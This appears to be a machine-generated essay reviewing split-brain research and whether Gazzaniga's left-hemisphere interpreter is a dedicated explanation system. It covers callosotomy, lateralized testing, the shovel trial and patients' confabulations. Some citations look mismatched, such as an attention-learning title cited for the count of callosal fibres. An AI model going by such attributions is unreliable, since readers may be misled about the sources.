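# The split-brain left-hemisphere interpreter as evidence for a dedicated explanation-generating system

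## Split-brain surgery and how one hemisphere is tested at a time

The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga believes that a process in the left half of the brain generates explanations of events, including a person's own actions and feelings. He calls this process the left-hemisphere interpreter. He and his student Joseph LeDoux came to the idea in the 1970s, when a patient whose two hemispheres surgeons had disconnected gave fluent but wrong reasons for things he had just done. It is still unclear how well the evidence supports a dedicated system, meaning one that is specialized for explaining and separable from general language and reasoning. The question now also arises for language models, in which a single network produces both an answer and the explanation of it.

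### What surgeons cut, and what they leave

The two hemispheres of the brain exchange most of their information through the corpus callosum, a broad band of nerve fibres deep between them. It contains an estimated 200 million fibres (*The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*), which are roughly ordered from front to back by the kind of information they carry (Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, 2000, *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*). Fibres at the front connect the frontal lobes. Behind them are regions that carry signals about movement, then touch, then hearing, and the rear end, called the splenium, carries visual signals.

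The brain needs such a link because much of it works on one side only. Westerhausen (2022) explains in *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* that the sensory pathways send most of their information to the opposite hemisphere, and the callosum combines the information from the two sides. It also lets areas that exist mainly on one side, such as the language areas, use information that arrives on the other.

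Epileptic seizures can also spread through the callosum from the hemisphere where they start to the other one. Cutting the callosum, an operation called callosotomy or split-brain surgery, blocks this spread. It is a last resort for people whom drugs have not helped. Surgeons in Rochester, New York, tried it on 26 patients in the 1940s with disappointing results, and it returned to use in the 1960s after a patient in California improved markedly. Outcomes still vary a good deal. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe three recent patients with complete callosotomies. Two had no seizures afterwards, while the third had only 20 per cent fewer drop seizures, in which a person suddenly falls.

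Callosotomy usually spares the anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures, which are much smaller bundles that also join the two hemispheres. A more radical operation, commissurotomy, also cuts the anterior and hippocampal commissures. Writers often use the two names interchangeably, which matters when comparing patients. Both operations leave the structures below the cortex intact. One of these, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in their review *Split-Brain*. Its twelve authors disagree about how complete the separation is.

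In the first weeks or months after surgery, some patients have alarming symptoms. The left hand may behave as though it belonged to someone else. One woman who had the operation in 1979 took two or three hours to do her weekly shopping because one hand would reach for an item and the other would interfere. These problems had mostly passed after about a year, which is typical. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists "social ordinariness" first among the features of the split-brain syndrome, meaning that nobody would notice anything unusual in company. Researchers therefore need tests that exploit the way the nervous system divides its input and output to detect the disconnection.

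### Left side, right hemisphere

When a person looks straight at a dot, everything they see to the left of it is in the left visual field, and everything to the right is in the right visual field. Each eye sees part of both fields. Behind the eyes, at a junction called the optic chiasm, the fibres from the inner half of each retina cross to the other side of the brain, while the rest stay on their own side. As a result, signals from the left visual field reach the right hemisphere whichever eye picked them up, and signals from the right visual field reach the left hemisphere. If the callosum is intact, the information then passes between the hemispheres almost at once, so healthy people never notice the division.

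The hands are wired similarly. Touch signals from the left hand travel mainly to the right hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fingers. Both hemispheres help move the upper arm, though de Haan's group regard it as unsettled how much the hemisphere on the same side as the arm contributes. A fine finger movement is therefore a better guide to which hemisphere produced a response than a movement of the whole arm.

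In most people, the areas that produce speech lie in the left hemisphere, but an experimenter should check this for each patient. Doctors can do so before surgery with the Wada test, in which they inject a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery that supplies one hemisphere and see whether the patient can still talk. By this test, all of Bekir and colleagues' patients had language in the left hemisphere. The result may not hold for life, because a few split-brain patients have developed some speech from the right hemisphere years after the operation.

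Together, these facts produce the odd results that made the patients famous. When an experimenter flashes "hot" to the left of the dot and "dog" to the right, a patient with speech in the left hemisphere reports only "dog". Asked to draw with the left hand, the same patient draws a fire. The patient neither says nor draws "hot dog", the idea that anyone with an intact callosum would get from the two words.

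### One trial, step by step

*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a typical arrangement. The patient, P.S., sat about a metre from a screen and fixed his eyes on a dot in the centre. A slide projector with an electronic shutter then flashed a word to the left or right of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds. This method, called lateralized presentation, requires a short flash because the eyes take roughly 200 milliseconds to begin moving to a new target. The word was gone before P.S. could look at it, so only the opposite hemisphere received it directly. Some later laboratories avoided the time limit by using an eye tracker that shifts the image whenever the gaze moves, so that a picture can stay up longer and still fall on one side of the visual field.

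Suppose a picture of a spoon is flashed to the left of the dot. The experimenter then asks the patient to point with his left hand to whichever of several pictures on the table goes with what he saw, and he points to the spoon. When the experimenter asks him to say what was on the screen, he usually says nothing was there, or guesses, because speech depends on the left hemisphere, which did not receive the picture.

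A wrong spoken answer proves little on its own, because the patient may have blinked, lost interest or misunderstood the task. Researchers therefore compare two kinds of trial. In an uncrossed trial, the same hemisphere receives the stimulus and controls the response, as when a patient names something shown in the right visual field. In a crossed trial, one hemisphere receives the stimulus and the other must respond. Bekir and colleagues diagnose a disconnection only if a patient beats chance on the uncrossed trials of a task and performs at chance on the crossed ones. In one of their tests, the experimenter holds up between one and five fingers at the edge of the patient's vision, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For tasks in which the left hand fails to obey a spoken instruction, they add a control in which the patient watches the experimenter make the gesture and copies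 it. If the left hand can copy a thumbs-up but cannot produce one on request, weakness or lack of effort does not explain the failure.

The logic is sound, but bedside versions of these tests have so few trials that a score at chance is weak evidence that no information crossed between the hemispheres. In the touch test, a blindfolded patient tries to name five objects held in each hand. A patient who named three of the five left-hand objects would not differ significantly from a guesser, who would have a probability of about 0.058 of doing at least that well.

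In most split-brain research, experimenters use the patient's spoken reply to check that the left hemisphere lacked the information, but in studies of the interpreter, the reply is the data. Experimenters use the flash and the pointing hand to produce an action whose real cause they know but the speaking hemisphere does not.

### From Sperry's animals to P.S.

The method grew out of research into the corpus callosum, the largest fibre bundle in the brain. It had no obvious function, because the Rochester patients of the 1940s had seemed much the same after surgery as before. Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, studied the problem in cats and monkeys. In some animals he cut only the optic chiasm, so that each eye supplied only the hemisphere on its own side. In others he also cut the callosum and other commissures. He trained the animals to perform a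 task with one eye covered, then moved the cover to the other eye. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*, report that animals with only the chiasm cut carried on as before, but those that had also lost the commissures had to learn the task from the beginning.

Two Los Angeles neurosurgeons, Philip Vogel and Joseph Bogen, operated on the human patients known as the California series. According to *Visions of the Split Brain* (Corballis, 2010), their early operations also cut the anterior and hippocampal commissures, while later ones were usually less radical. Gazzaniga, then a graduate student in Sperry's laboratory, tested the patients. Because the surgeons had left the optic chiasm intact, covering one eye would not have limited visual input to one hemisphere, so he briefly flashed pictures on either side of a fixation point.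 The first patient, a former paratrooper known as W.J., had his operation in 1962. When pictures appeared on his left, he said that he saw nothing, but his left hand pressed a button for each one. Sperry shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work, which clarified how the two hemispheres are specialized (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*).

A second series of operations began in New England in the early 1970s. Donald Wilson, a neurosurgeon at Dartmouth in New Hampshire, performed 20 of them before his death in 1982, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *splitting the brain*, and he invited Gazzaniga to study his patients. Wilson later divided the callosum in two stages and also cut the hippocampal commissure. Gazzaniga's group also tested V.P., who had her callosotomy at 27. Her surgeons meant to cut the whole callosum, but a later MRI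 scan showed surviving fibres at both ends, according to Funnell (2000), *Insights into the functional specificity of the human corpus callosum*. Surgeons who operated before MRI existed had no comparable way to check their work.

Four patients from this small population supply much of the evidence about the interpreter.

| Patient | Research series | Surgery | What the surgeons cut |
|---|---|---|---|
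| L.B. | California | 1965 | Corpus callosum, anterior commissure and hippocampal commissure |
| P.S. | New England | January 1976 | Corpus callosum, completely |
| J.W. | New England | 1979, in two stages | Corpus callosum, completely; MRI later confirmed it |
| V.P. | Tested with the New England patients | 1979 | Corpus callosum, with some fibres left at the front and rear ends |

The idea of the interpreter started with P.S., a right-handed boy who had suffered severe convulsions at about age two, with a focus in the left temporal lobe. His seizures returned at ten and resisted treatment. After the operation, LeDoux and Gazzaniga found that he could understand words shown only to his right hemisphere and answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. They had seen this ability in no other split-brain patient.

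The experimenter put personal questions to P.S.'s right hemisphere by asking aloud, "Who blank?", while the missing words, "are you?", appeared on the screen to the left of the fixation dot. P.S. spelled "Paul", his own name. When asked in the same way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he regularly said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. He could not name the words on the screen on any of these trials. He also rated words from good to bad by pointing to a number. In one session, he consistently rated words more negatively when they were shown to his right hemisphere. About a month later, with a different scale and a list of people and things from his own life, both hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words.

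LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each of the boy's hemispheres had its own consciousness. One-word answers from one teenager are limited evidence for that conclusion, and they themselves warned that he showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not necessarily what normally does. For the study of explanations, it mattered more that an experimenter could prompt him to act by showing a written word to his right hemisphere, then ask him aloud why he had done it.

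P.S.'s answers are the classic examples of confabulation in a split-brain patient. A confabulation is a sincere but false or ungrounded account, as distinct from a lie or a guess offered as a guess. If a patient with no information about the cause of an action names the true cause by luck, the answer is ungrounded and still a confabulation, because no information about the cause contributed to it. The researchers knew what they had flashed to P.S. and to which side, so they could tell that his reasons were wrong. For example, after his right hemisphere received a snow scene, he chose a picture of a shovel and explained the choice by talking about a chicken shed.

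## What patients said about actions their right hemispheres began

### The shovel trial and its retellings

In the shovel trial, the experimenters flashed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. From a set of cards, his right hand picked out a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Both choices were correct. When the experimenters asked him about them, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

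Later writers agree on that much but differ on what P.S. was asked. The philosopher Hirstein (2000), in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, writes that the experimenters asked him why he had chosen the two items, and that his answer began "Oh, that's simple". In an undated teaching page, *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, he was asked what he had seen on the screen. He replied "I saw a claw and I picked the chicken", then added that you have to clean out the shed with a shovel. The page seems to follow *The Integrated Mind*, the 1978 book in which Gazzaniga and LeDoux reported the trial. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), Gazzaniga writes that the experimenters asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel.

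These differences affect what the trial is evidence for, because no single version clearly shows both an urge to explain and a false explanation. If the experimenters asked only what P.S. had seen, he volunteered the remark about the chicken shed, which suggests an urge to explain. But then it is less clear that he said anything false, since people do clean sheds with shovels and the remark only hints at why his hand had moved. If they asked why he had chosen the two cards, he gave a false cause, but it isn't surprising that he gave a reason when asked for one.

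The retellings also differ about who P.S. thought had chosen the shovel. According to a caption in the Scientific American article, he said that his right hemisphere had chosen it to clean out the shed. He doesn't mention a hemisphere in either version that quotes him. The caption attributes the experimenters' theory of the event to him.

The same article also describes the cards inconsistently. In the main text, four pictures lie in front of the patient, but in the caption each hemisphere gets four small pictures of its own. The layout matters because it determines what the speaking hemisphere could see when the patient was questioned. P.S. talked about a shovel, so his left hemisphere had almost certainly seen that card or his hand pointing at it. He therefore lacked only the snow scene, and a chicken shed was a good guess from the claw, the chicken, the shovel and the position of both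 hands.

According to the *Experiments With Subjects* page, the patient offered his explanation as a statement of fact rather than a guess, and the same kind of response occurred "trial after trial". The opening words in Hirstein's version, "Oh, that's simple", also sound confident. But the page doesn't include transcripts of the other trials or give their number, and the people judging his tone already knew that he was wrong.

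### Commands to laugh, rub, box and stand

An experimenter can also prompt an action by flashing a written command to the right hemisphere. This works only if that hemisphere can read, and in most people it cannot. Gazzaniga wrote in Scientific American that his first three cases turned out to be unusual in this respect. The command trials therefore come from a group that is very small and untypical even for split-brain research.

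Three of the best-known commands appear on the *Experiments With Subjects* page, which calls the patient "he" in some lines and "she" in others. After the word "laugh", the patient laughed and, when asked why, said "Oh...you guys are really something". After "rub", the patient's left hand scratched the back of the right hand. The experimenter asked what the command had been, and the patient said "itch". In the third trial, the patient had to take up the position of whatever word appeared. When the word "boxer" appeared, the patient raised both fists and, when asked for the word, correctly said "boxer".

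In the third trial, the patient worked out the word from the position of their own body. When the experimenters repeated the trial while restraining the patient, the patient reported seeing nothing. Once free to move, the patient took up the pose and said "O.K., it was boxer". So the word had not reached the left hemisphere in a form the patient could speak, as it might have if the method had failed and shown the word to that hemisphere.

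Of the demonstrations, this comes closest to a controlled experiment, and it suggests how the wrong answers arise. In both cases, the patient noticed an action and inferred what would explain it. Raised fists strongly suggest boxing, so that inference was correct. Scratching is more ambiguous. The speaking hemisphere could feel the scratching on the right hand as well as see it, so "itch" was a reasonable inference, though a wrong one.

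The restrained trial also shows a limit. With no action to account for, the patient made nothing up.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, describe a patient who stood up after a command to his right hemisphere. Asked why, he said he was thirsty and wanted to get a drink. LeDoux has reported a different answer to the same command, so it is unclear whether there was one such trial or several. The patient's explanation goes further than the one about the itch, because he gave himself a motive that no onlooker could see. He may have been thirsty, but he was wrong that thirst made him stand up.

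Hirstein describes another patient, who laughed when a picture of a naked woman was shown only to his right hemisphere. When asked why, he said, "That's a funny machine you've got there." He was presumably amused, whereas the earlier patient had laughed on command. Both attributed their laughter to something in the room that might be funny. The earlier patient cited the experimenters, and this one cited their equipment.

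### Bells, faces and thumbs

Corballis (2003), in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter*, reports another famous case, that of J.W. from the New England series. An experimenter showed J.W. a bell tower in his left visual field and asked him to point with his left hand to one of four pictures of musical instruments. He chose the bell and explained that he "must have heard a bell ringing" on his way into the laboratory.

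By saying "must have", J.W. more or less told the experimenter that he was making an inference. Someone who says "I must have left my keys in the car", for example, does not remember leaving them there. On this evidence, split-brain patients do not always state their reasons as plain fact.

Gazzaniga described the bell trial differently in a 2000 review. There the stimuli were words, with "bell" going to the right hemisphere and "music" to the left, and J.W.'s answer was also worded differently. There may have been two trials, or someone may have misremembered one. The difference matters because a man who has just read "music" has a reason to pick a bell. Part of his explanation would then rest on something his left hemisphere received, which is not true of the version with the bell tower.

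The same complication affects a drawing that Marinsek and Gazzaniga discuss. An experimenter showed the word "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to his left, and the patient drew a smiling face. When asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?" He knew why he had drawn a face, so only the smile needed explaining. His reply is also a joke in the form of a question, which makes it hard to score as true or false.

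Drawings are difficult evidence to interpret because both hemispheres may contribute to them. Gazzaniga describes in Scientific American how he and a colleague nearly misread one. They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words. When they tried "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper instead of a tall building. The hemispheres had taken turns drawing, and their ideas were combined only on the paper. A patient who explains a finished drawing may therefore be explaining some lines that his left hemisphere drew and others that it only saw.

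In a session published in 1979, Roger Sperry, Eran Zaidel and Dahlia Zaidel showed pictures to the right hemisphere of L.B., the patient from the California series, who judged each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. L.B. made his best-known remark, "Guess I'm antisocial," when the experimenter questioned his third thumbs-down in a row.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga find it significant that L.B. did not say that his right brain was being antisocial, or that someone else had turned the thumb down. They take his remark as evidence of an "illusion of unity", in which patients feel like one person even though, according to Marinsek and Gazzaniga, each hemisphere has its own conscious mind. L.B. did take responsibility for the gesture, but he hedged and was probably joking. He also may not have been wrong, since they report that the right hemisphere's ratings in this study matched what he said aloud. If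 he disliked the pictures with both hemispheres, his remark was a fair if exaggerated description of his attitude.

### Patients who offered no reason

Split-brain patients have been unable to explain their own behaviour on several recorded occasions. Such occasions should be rare if we take literally Gazzaniga's statement that the interpreter is "driven to generate explanations and hypotheses regardless of circumstances", which Marinsek and Gazzaniga quote with approval.

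J.W. once drew a telephone and answered "No" when the experimenter asked whether he knew why. A patient known as "Joe" drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared in his left visual field. De Haan and colleagues write that his comments showed no insight at all into why he had drawn it. That description would fit whether he made up a reason or had none, but they don't mention a made-up reason.

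The oldest example comes from one of the first people to have the operation, whom Van Wagenen and Herren quoted in 1940. She would try to open a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left, or put on a dress with one hand and pull it off with the other. "The muscles of my left side do not coordinate very well," she said. Her diagnosis was not quite right, but she admitted that she could not fully control her left hand and did not invent a purpose for its actions. Marinsek and Gazzaniga conclude that when the hands conflict, patients can lose their sense of control but still feel that they are one person.

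A simpler explanation may be that she had no plausible motive to offer. Someone who stands up might want a drink, but no ordinary motive explains putting on a dress and taking it off at the same time. Perhaps patients explain an action when a plausible reason is available and otherwise admit that they are puzzled. P.S. had the chicken to build on, and the patient who drew the smile had the word "face", but "Joe" had nothing similar for his hat. The pattern is far from perfect, since the man who stood up had no such help and still explained himself. Researchers could test this idea by giving the right hemisphere commands that vary in how easy they are to rationalize.

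Some answers reflect partial knowledge rather than confabulation or ignorance. Hirstein mentions a patient whose right hemisphere was shown a picture of Hitler. The patient could not say who it was, but said that the person had done something negative. Hirstein suggests that emotional information crossed through pathways below the cortex, in which case the patient was vaguely reporting something true.

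Split-brain patients can often say aloud that something appeared in the left visual field, and where, even when they cannot identify it. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that patients in the early studies who said they saw nothing may have meant that they could not recognize the object or find its name.

### How often patients made something up

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often split-brain patients gave a false reason, said they were guessing, or said they did not know. For explanations, the phrase "trial after trial" is about the most specific description of frequency in the literature.

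A few quoted remarks don't show how often a patient made up reasons, and this gap is serious because experimenters saw these patients so often. Gazzaniga (1988), in *Interhemispheric Integration*, notes that researchers had by then studied P.S. for 11 years. He is known for a handful of remarks from that time, and people tend to repeat the striking ones. Suppose an experimenter prompts 200 actions and asks about each. The patient might make up a reason on 180 of the trials or on 20, and either would supply more than enough good quotations for a textbook. The first result would suggest something like a drive to explain, while the second would suggest a man who usually admits he has no idea and occasionally convinces himself of an answer.

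The closest thing to a rate comes from a study Hirstein took part in, where patients named objects instead of explaining actions. The participants, L.B. and A.A., were both early California patients. Each fixed his eyes on the nose of an assistant sitting about four feet away. On each trial the experimenter picked one of about ten objects and held it either in the patient's left visual field, where only the right hemisphere could see it, or behind his head, where neither could. The patient then had to name it.

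The researchers ignored correct answers and calculated

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + "don't know" answers).

If a patient gave six wrong names and said "I don't know" four times, for example, he would score 0.6. A high score is meant to show that the patient failed to recognize his own ignorance, since a person who lacks an answer does better to admit it than to give a false one. By this measure, the patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere could see the object as when the object was hidden. They rated their confidence from one to five after each answer and were significantly less confident when the object was hidden. When the experimenters asked "Are you sure?" after a wrong name, the patients would answer "yep" or "positive" at once.

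Hirstein does not report the underlying scores, but no score can exceed 1, so if one was about double the other, the lower was at most about 0.5. This means that when the object was behind the patient's head, at least about half of the replies that were not correct must have been "I don't know". These two patients could therefore admit ignorance, at least about names.

Hirstein thinks the right hemisphere may send the left a signal that it has the answer, without sending the answer itself, so that the patient feels confident and produces a name. But the result also has a simpler explanation. If patients can tell that something is in the left visual field, as de Haan and colleagues report, they have much more reason to attempt a name for it than for an object they cannot see at all. A better comparison would keep an object visible in both conditions but make it unrecognizable in one. Hirstein's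 signal would be a good explanation if patients named the recognizable objects wrongly more often and with more confidence, and unnecessary if they did not.

The study also provides little evidence about the reasons patients give for their actions. A patient who fails to name a spoon can stop there, but a patient who sees his own hand resting on a picture of a shovel seems to have something to explain. People might confabulate much more or much less about their actions than about objects.

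### What the question takes for granted

The question "Why did you choose that?" presupposes that the person asked made a choice and had a reason for it. He can avoid confirming this only by rejecting the question, with an answer such as "I didn't choose it, my left hand did". That would be an odd thing to say, especially for P.S., who could see his own hand pointing at the card and knew that nobody had moved it for him.

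The presupposition that P.S. chose the shovel may be true. He did choose it if "P.S." means the whole person, and his right hemisphere had an excellent reason for the choice. His mistake was about what that reason was. It is an easy mistake to make because the "you" in the question refers to both the part of the brain that acted and the part that answers.

The table sets the questions beside the replies. The wording of some of the questions is approximate.

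| Question | What the patient had done | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions: what he saw, why he chose the cards, why the left hand was pointing | P.S. pointed to a shovel | You clean out the chicken shed with it |
| Why did you stand up? | Stood up | He was thirsty and wanted a drink |
| Why are you laughing? | Laughed on command | "Oh...you guys are really something" |
| Why did you choose the bell? | J.W. pointed to a bell | He "must have heard a bell ringing" |
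| Why did you draw that? | Drew a smiling face | "Who wants a sad face around?" |
| Do you know why you drew that? | J.W. drew a telephone | "No" |
| What was the command? | Scratched the right hand with the left | "itch" |
| What was the word? | Raised both fists | "boxer" |
| What was the word? | Nothing, because of the restraint | Saw nothing |

Patients who were asked a "why" question gave reasons, those asked to name a word gave one or said they saw nothing, and J.W., who was asked a question that could be answered "no", said no. This pattern could be coincidence, because there were so few trials and we can't know how they were chosen. We would also expect it if the patients were just being cooperative, and to that extent the replies are poor evidence of an inner drive to explain.

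The shovel trial is the main obstacle to this reading and the only trial that could settle the matter, but what the experimenters asked P.S. is in dispute. If they asked only what he had seen, he gave a reason that nobody had requested. If they asked why his left hand was pointing, he gave a reason even though they had not told him that he had made the choice. The wording explains much of his answer only if they asked why he chose the cards.

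A simple experiment could test how much the wording of the question matters. The experimenter would give the right hemisphere a series of commands and, after each action, ask a question chosen at random, such as "Why did you do that?", "Do you know why you did that?" or "Did you mean to do that?" On some trials the command would go to the left hemisphere instead, so that the patient knew the answer. If patients often made up reasons whichever question they were asked, politeness alone would not explain it. If they did so mostly after "Why did you do that?", much of the drive to explain would be coming from the experimenter.

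Hirstein thinks an interpreter would explain how a patient fluently comes up with a reason, but not why he fails to notice that the reason is baseless. He proposes that the isolated left hemisphere also cannot judge how plausible its own answers are. Detecting that a usual source of information is missing requires a system to keep track of its sources, which is a sophisticated ability. A system without it will carry on with whatever information it has. On this account, the striking thing about P.S. is that he felt no doubt. A man with ordinary powers of explanation might have given the same answers if nothing warned him that he lacked the relevant facts.

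### What single trials can establish

Because the experimenter controls the cause of the action, one well-documented trial is enough to show that a person can fluently give a reason for something he has just done without any information about why he did it. The shovel trial is enough, even though the question P.S. was asked is disputed, provided that he meant the shed as his reason. His mistake is also some evidence that the method worked, because he would not have needed the chicken shed to explain the shovel if the snow scene had reached his left hemisphere.

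Correct or partly correct answers are harder to interpret, and became more so as the patients' abilities changed. Gazzaniga reports that P.S. eventually became able to pass the identity of anything he could name from one hemisphere to the other, apparently by its sound. When one hemisphere received "rows", the other was as likely to understand "rose" as "rows". According to Scientific American, J.W. began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery, which would be around 1992. Corballis does not date the bell trial, and if it took place after that, J.W.'s spoken answer may not have come from his left hemisphere.

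Demonstrations of this kind also cannot show that the left hemisphere specializes in explaining. The patients answered aloud, so a right hemisphere without speech would have seemed to have no explanations even if it could form them. The answers also do not require a dedicated system beyond ordinary language and reasoning. P.S. could see a claw, a chicken, a shovel and his own hands, and a stranger with the same view might well have come up with the chicken shed too. More remarks like his would not settle the matter. The experimenter would need a task that both hemispheres can answer without speaking, and on which an explainer would respond differently from someone who merely observes.

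## What it means to claim a dedicated explanation system

Gazzaniga has described the interpreter in several ways since the 1970s, and he claims much more in his later descriptions than in his earlier ones. P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed is good evidence for some of these versions but almost none for others.

### How the claim grew

At first the idea was mostly about language. P.S. had a right hemisphere that was unusually good with language, and he also seemed to have two conscious minds. LeDoux and colleagues doubted this was a coincidence, and in 1977 they suggested that some of the richer parts of mental life might depend on a rich language system. A year later, in *The Integrated Mind*, Gazzaniga and LeDoux described a verbal self that makes sense of what the person does. Such a self doesn't require a dedicated system for explaining.

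In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga traces the idea of the interpreter to asking split-brain patients for reasons. He says the experimenters had studied these patients for 25 years before they "finally got around to asking" why the left hand had done something. The figure can't be right, because his first patient had surgery in 1962 and *The Integrated Mind* came out only 16 years later.

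In *The Social Brain* (1985), Gazzaniga described the mind as a collection of modules, specialized processes that work largely independently, and proposed that one in the left hemisphere interprets what the others do. Marinsek and Gazzaniga cite a 1989 paper by Gazzaniga when they define the interpreter as a "cognitive module" that creates causal explanations.

The claim also came to apply to people in general, not only split-brain patients. *The Left Brain's Interpreter*, a page of course notes on Gazzaniga's 1988 book *Mind Matters*, describes thousands of brain processes that run outside awareness. When one of them produces a movement or an emotion, the interpreter has to explain the result, which on this view makes conscious life an "afterthought".

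Since then, claims about the interpreter have expanded well beyond explaining a person's own behaviour. Gazzaniga told Science News, in Bruce Bower's (1996) *Whole-Brain Interpreter*, that a mechanism in the left brain is "constantly trying to find relationships between events that you encounter in the world". Roser and Gazzaniga (2004), in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds*, add that explanations of our perceptions, memories and actions build up into a personal narrative, which may be why consciousness feels unified. In a 2009 lecture, Gazzaniga credited the interpreter with the sense that there is a "me" making all of life's decisions (abstract published by the University of Edinburgh, 2024). He thinks this sense is misleading, because the brain makes millions of decisions at once and has no central place for making them.

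### Four readings of the interpreter

These descriptions contain at least four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Ordinary reasoning: whichever hemisphere can speak explains what it observes, with the same reasoning it would use about anything else.
2. Better causal inference: the left hemisphere is better than the right at working out causes and effects of every kind.
3. A dedicated system: the left hemisphere contains a distinct mechanism that is specialized for explaining and separable from language and general reasoning.
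4. Explanation from outside: everyone has this mechanism, and it explains their own actions from outside evidence, with no access to the real causes.

The verbal self described in 1978 requires only ordinary reasoning, while the 1989 definition describes a dedicated system. Gazzaniga's remark to Science News could refer to either a dedicated system or better causal inference. The course notes on *Mind Matters* come closest to describing explanation from outside.

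That last claim has two parts, and one could be true without the other. A psychologist could believe that people have no access to the causes of their actions but explain those actions with ordinary reasoning. Evidence that healthy people are often wrong about themselves is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a special mechanism.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that they use "left hemisphere" to mean the whole patient, including the structures below the cortex, minus the disconnected right hemisphere. The demonstrations therefore can't show that the left cortex alone produces an explanation.

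### From the patients to a dedicated system

To get from the patients' remarks to a dedicated system, we need an argument like this:

1. The right hemisphere began an action for a reason that the left hemisphere did not know.
2. The left hemisphere gave the spoken explanation.
3. It assembled the explanation from what it could observe and what it already knew.
4. It does this automatically, whether or not anyone asks for a reason.
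5. The right hemisphere would not do the same if the positions were reversed.
6. Neither language nor general reasoning accounts for the difference.
7. Therefore, the left hemisphere has a mechanism specialized for explaining.

The shovel trial supports the first three premises well, but the demonstrations do not establish the next three, which the conclusion requires.

The claim that explaining is automatic lacks a count of how often patients explained themselves unprompted. The claim about the right hemisphere needs a trial in which the left hemisphere acts and the right has to explain why. P.S. was ideal for such a trial because his right hemisphere could spell. LeDoux and colleagues asked it for his favourite person, and it spelled "Henry Wi Fozi", apparently a mixture of the actor Henry Winkler and his character Fonzie. They also asked what tomorrow was, and it correctly spelled "Sunday".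 But they don't report asking it why he had done something.

The missing trial would have been easy to set up. The experimenter could flash a command to the left hemisphere, let P.S. carry it out, then flash "why?" to the right hemisphere and give his left hand the Scrabble letters. If he had spelled out a plausible but wrong reason, the right hemisphere would have looked like an interpreter too.

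If he had spelled nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret. Goel (2015), in *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, suggests that the two frontal lobes differ in how well they tolerate an open question. If A is larger than both B and C, for example, you can't tell whether B is larger than C. Goel thinks the left prefrontal cortex tends to fill such gaps with background knowledge, while the right can leave them open. If so, a right hemisphere that gave no reason might simply be better at leaving a question open.

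### From patients to everyone

To extend the claim to healthy people, Gazzaniga must also assume that they know as little about the causes of their actions as P.S.'s left hemisphere knew about the snow scene. The split-brain cases can't support this assumption, because the surgery caused the patients' ignorance. With an intact corpus callosum, P.S. would presumably have said that the shovel was for the snow.

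Roser and Gazzaniga reply that we can observe the interpreter only when it makes obvious mistakes, which happens when it has too little information, as in split-brain patients and people with brain damage. Studying a hidden process through its mistakes is reasonable. Researchers have learned a lot about normal vision from visual illusions, for example.

But the reply leaves open what information the process normally receives. It might have causal access, meaning that the actual cause of an action influences the explanation. Or it might only ever have outside evidence, which in ordinary life is usually good enough to give the right answer. Either way, healthy people should mostly be right and split-brain patients should sometimes be wrong. To tell the two possibilities apart, we need cases where a healthy person's outside evidence points to the wrong cause. Someone with causal access could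 still name the right cause, while someone without it would make the same mistake as an observer.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga also argue that both hemispheres can introspect, which fits awkwardly with the strongest reading. Their evidence is partly that P.S. spelled out answers about his mood and the job he wanted. His right hemisphere might only have been producing learned associations, but they think this unlikely because Scrabble letters allow an unlimited number of answers. If they are right, people can know at least some of their own states through introspection. People could still lack access to the causes of their actions, since I can know that I want a drink without knowing what made me stand up. But wanting a drink is often what makes people stand up, so a defender of the strongest reading has to explain why introspection reveals the desire but never its effect on what they do.

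### Is it a module?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "module". In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg notes that part of the usual definition is "informational encapsulation". An encapsulated process uses only its own limited information and is unaffected by whatever else the person knows. Roser and Gazzaniga give the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is, even after you learn about the trick.

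Explanation seems to work in the opposite way. To explain the shovel as a tool for cleaning out the chicken shed, P.S. had to know that chickens live in sheds and make a mess, and that people clear up messes with shovels. Almost anything a person knows could help explain something, so an explanation system would be badly handicapped if it were encapsulated.

Goldberg is sceptical of strong modularity, which he thinks is more characteristic of the thalamus, deep in the brain, than of the cortex. He does allow for a weaker kind that emerges in the cortex as a skill becomes routine, perhaps more on the left side than on the right. Explaining oneself might be such a skill. Children have to account for their behaviour to parents and teachers from an early age, so they have had a great deal of practice by adulthood. Practice could then make explaining fast and fairly independent of other abilities,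 even if no interpreter had evolved.

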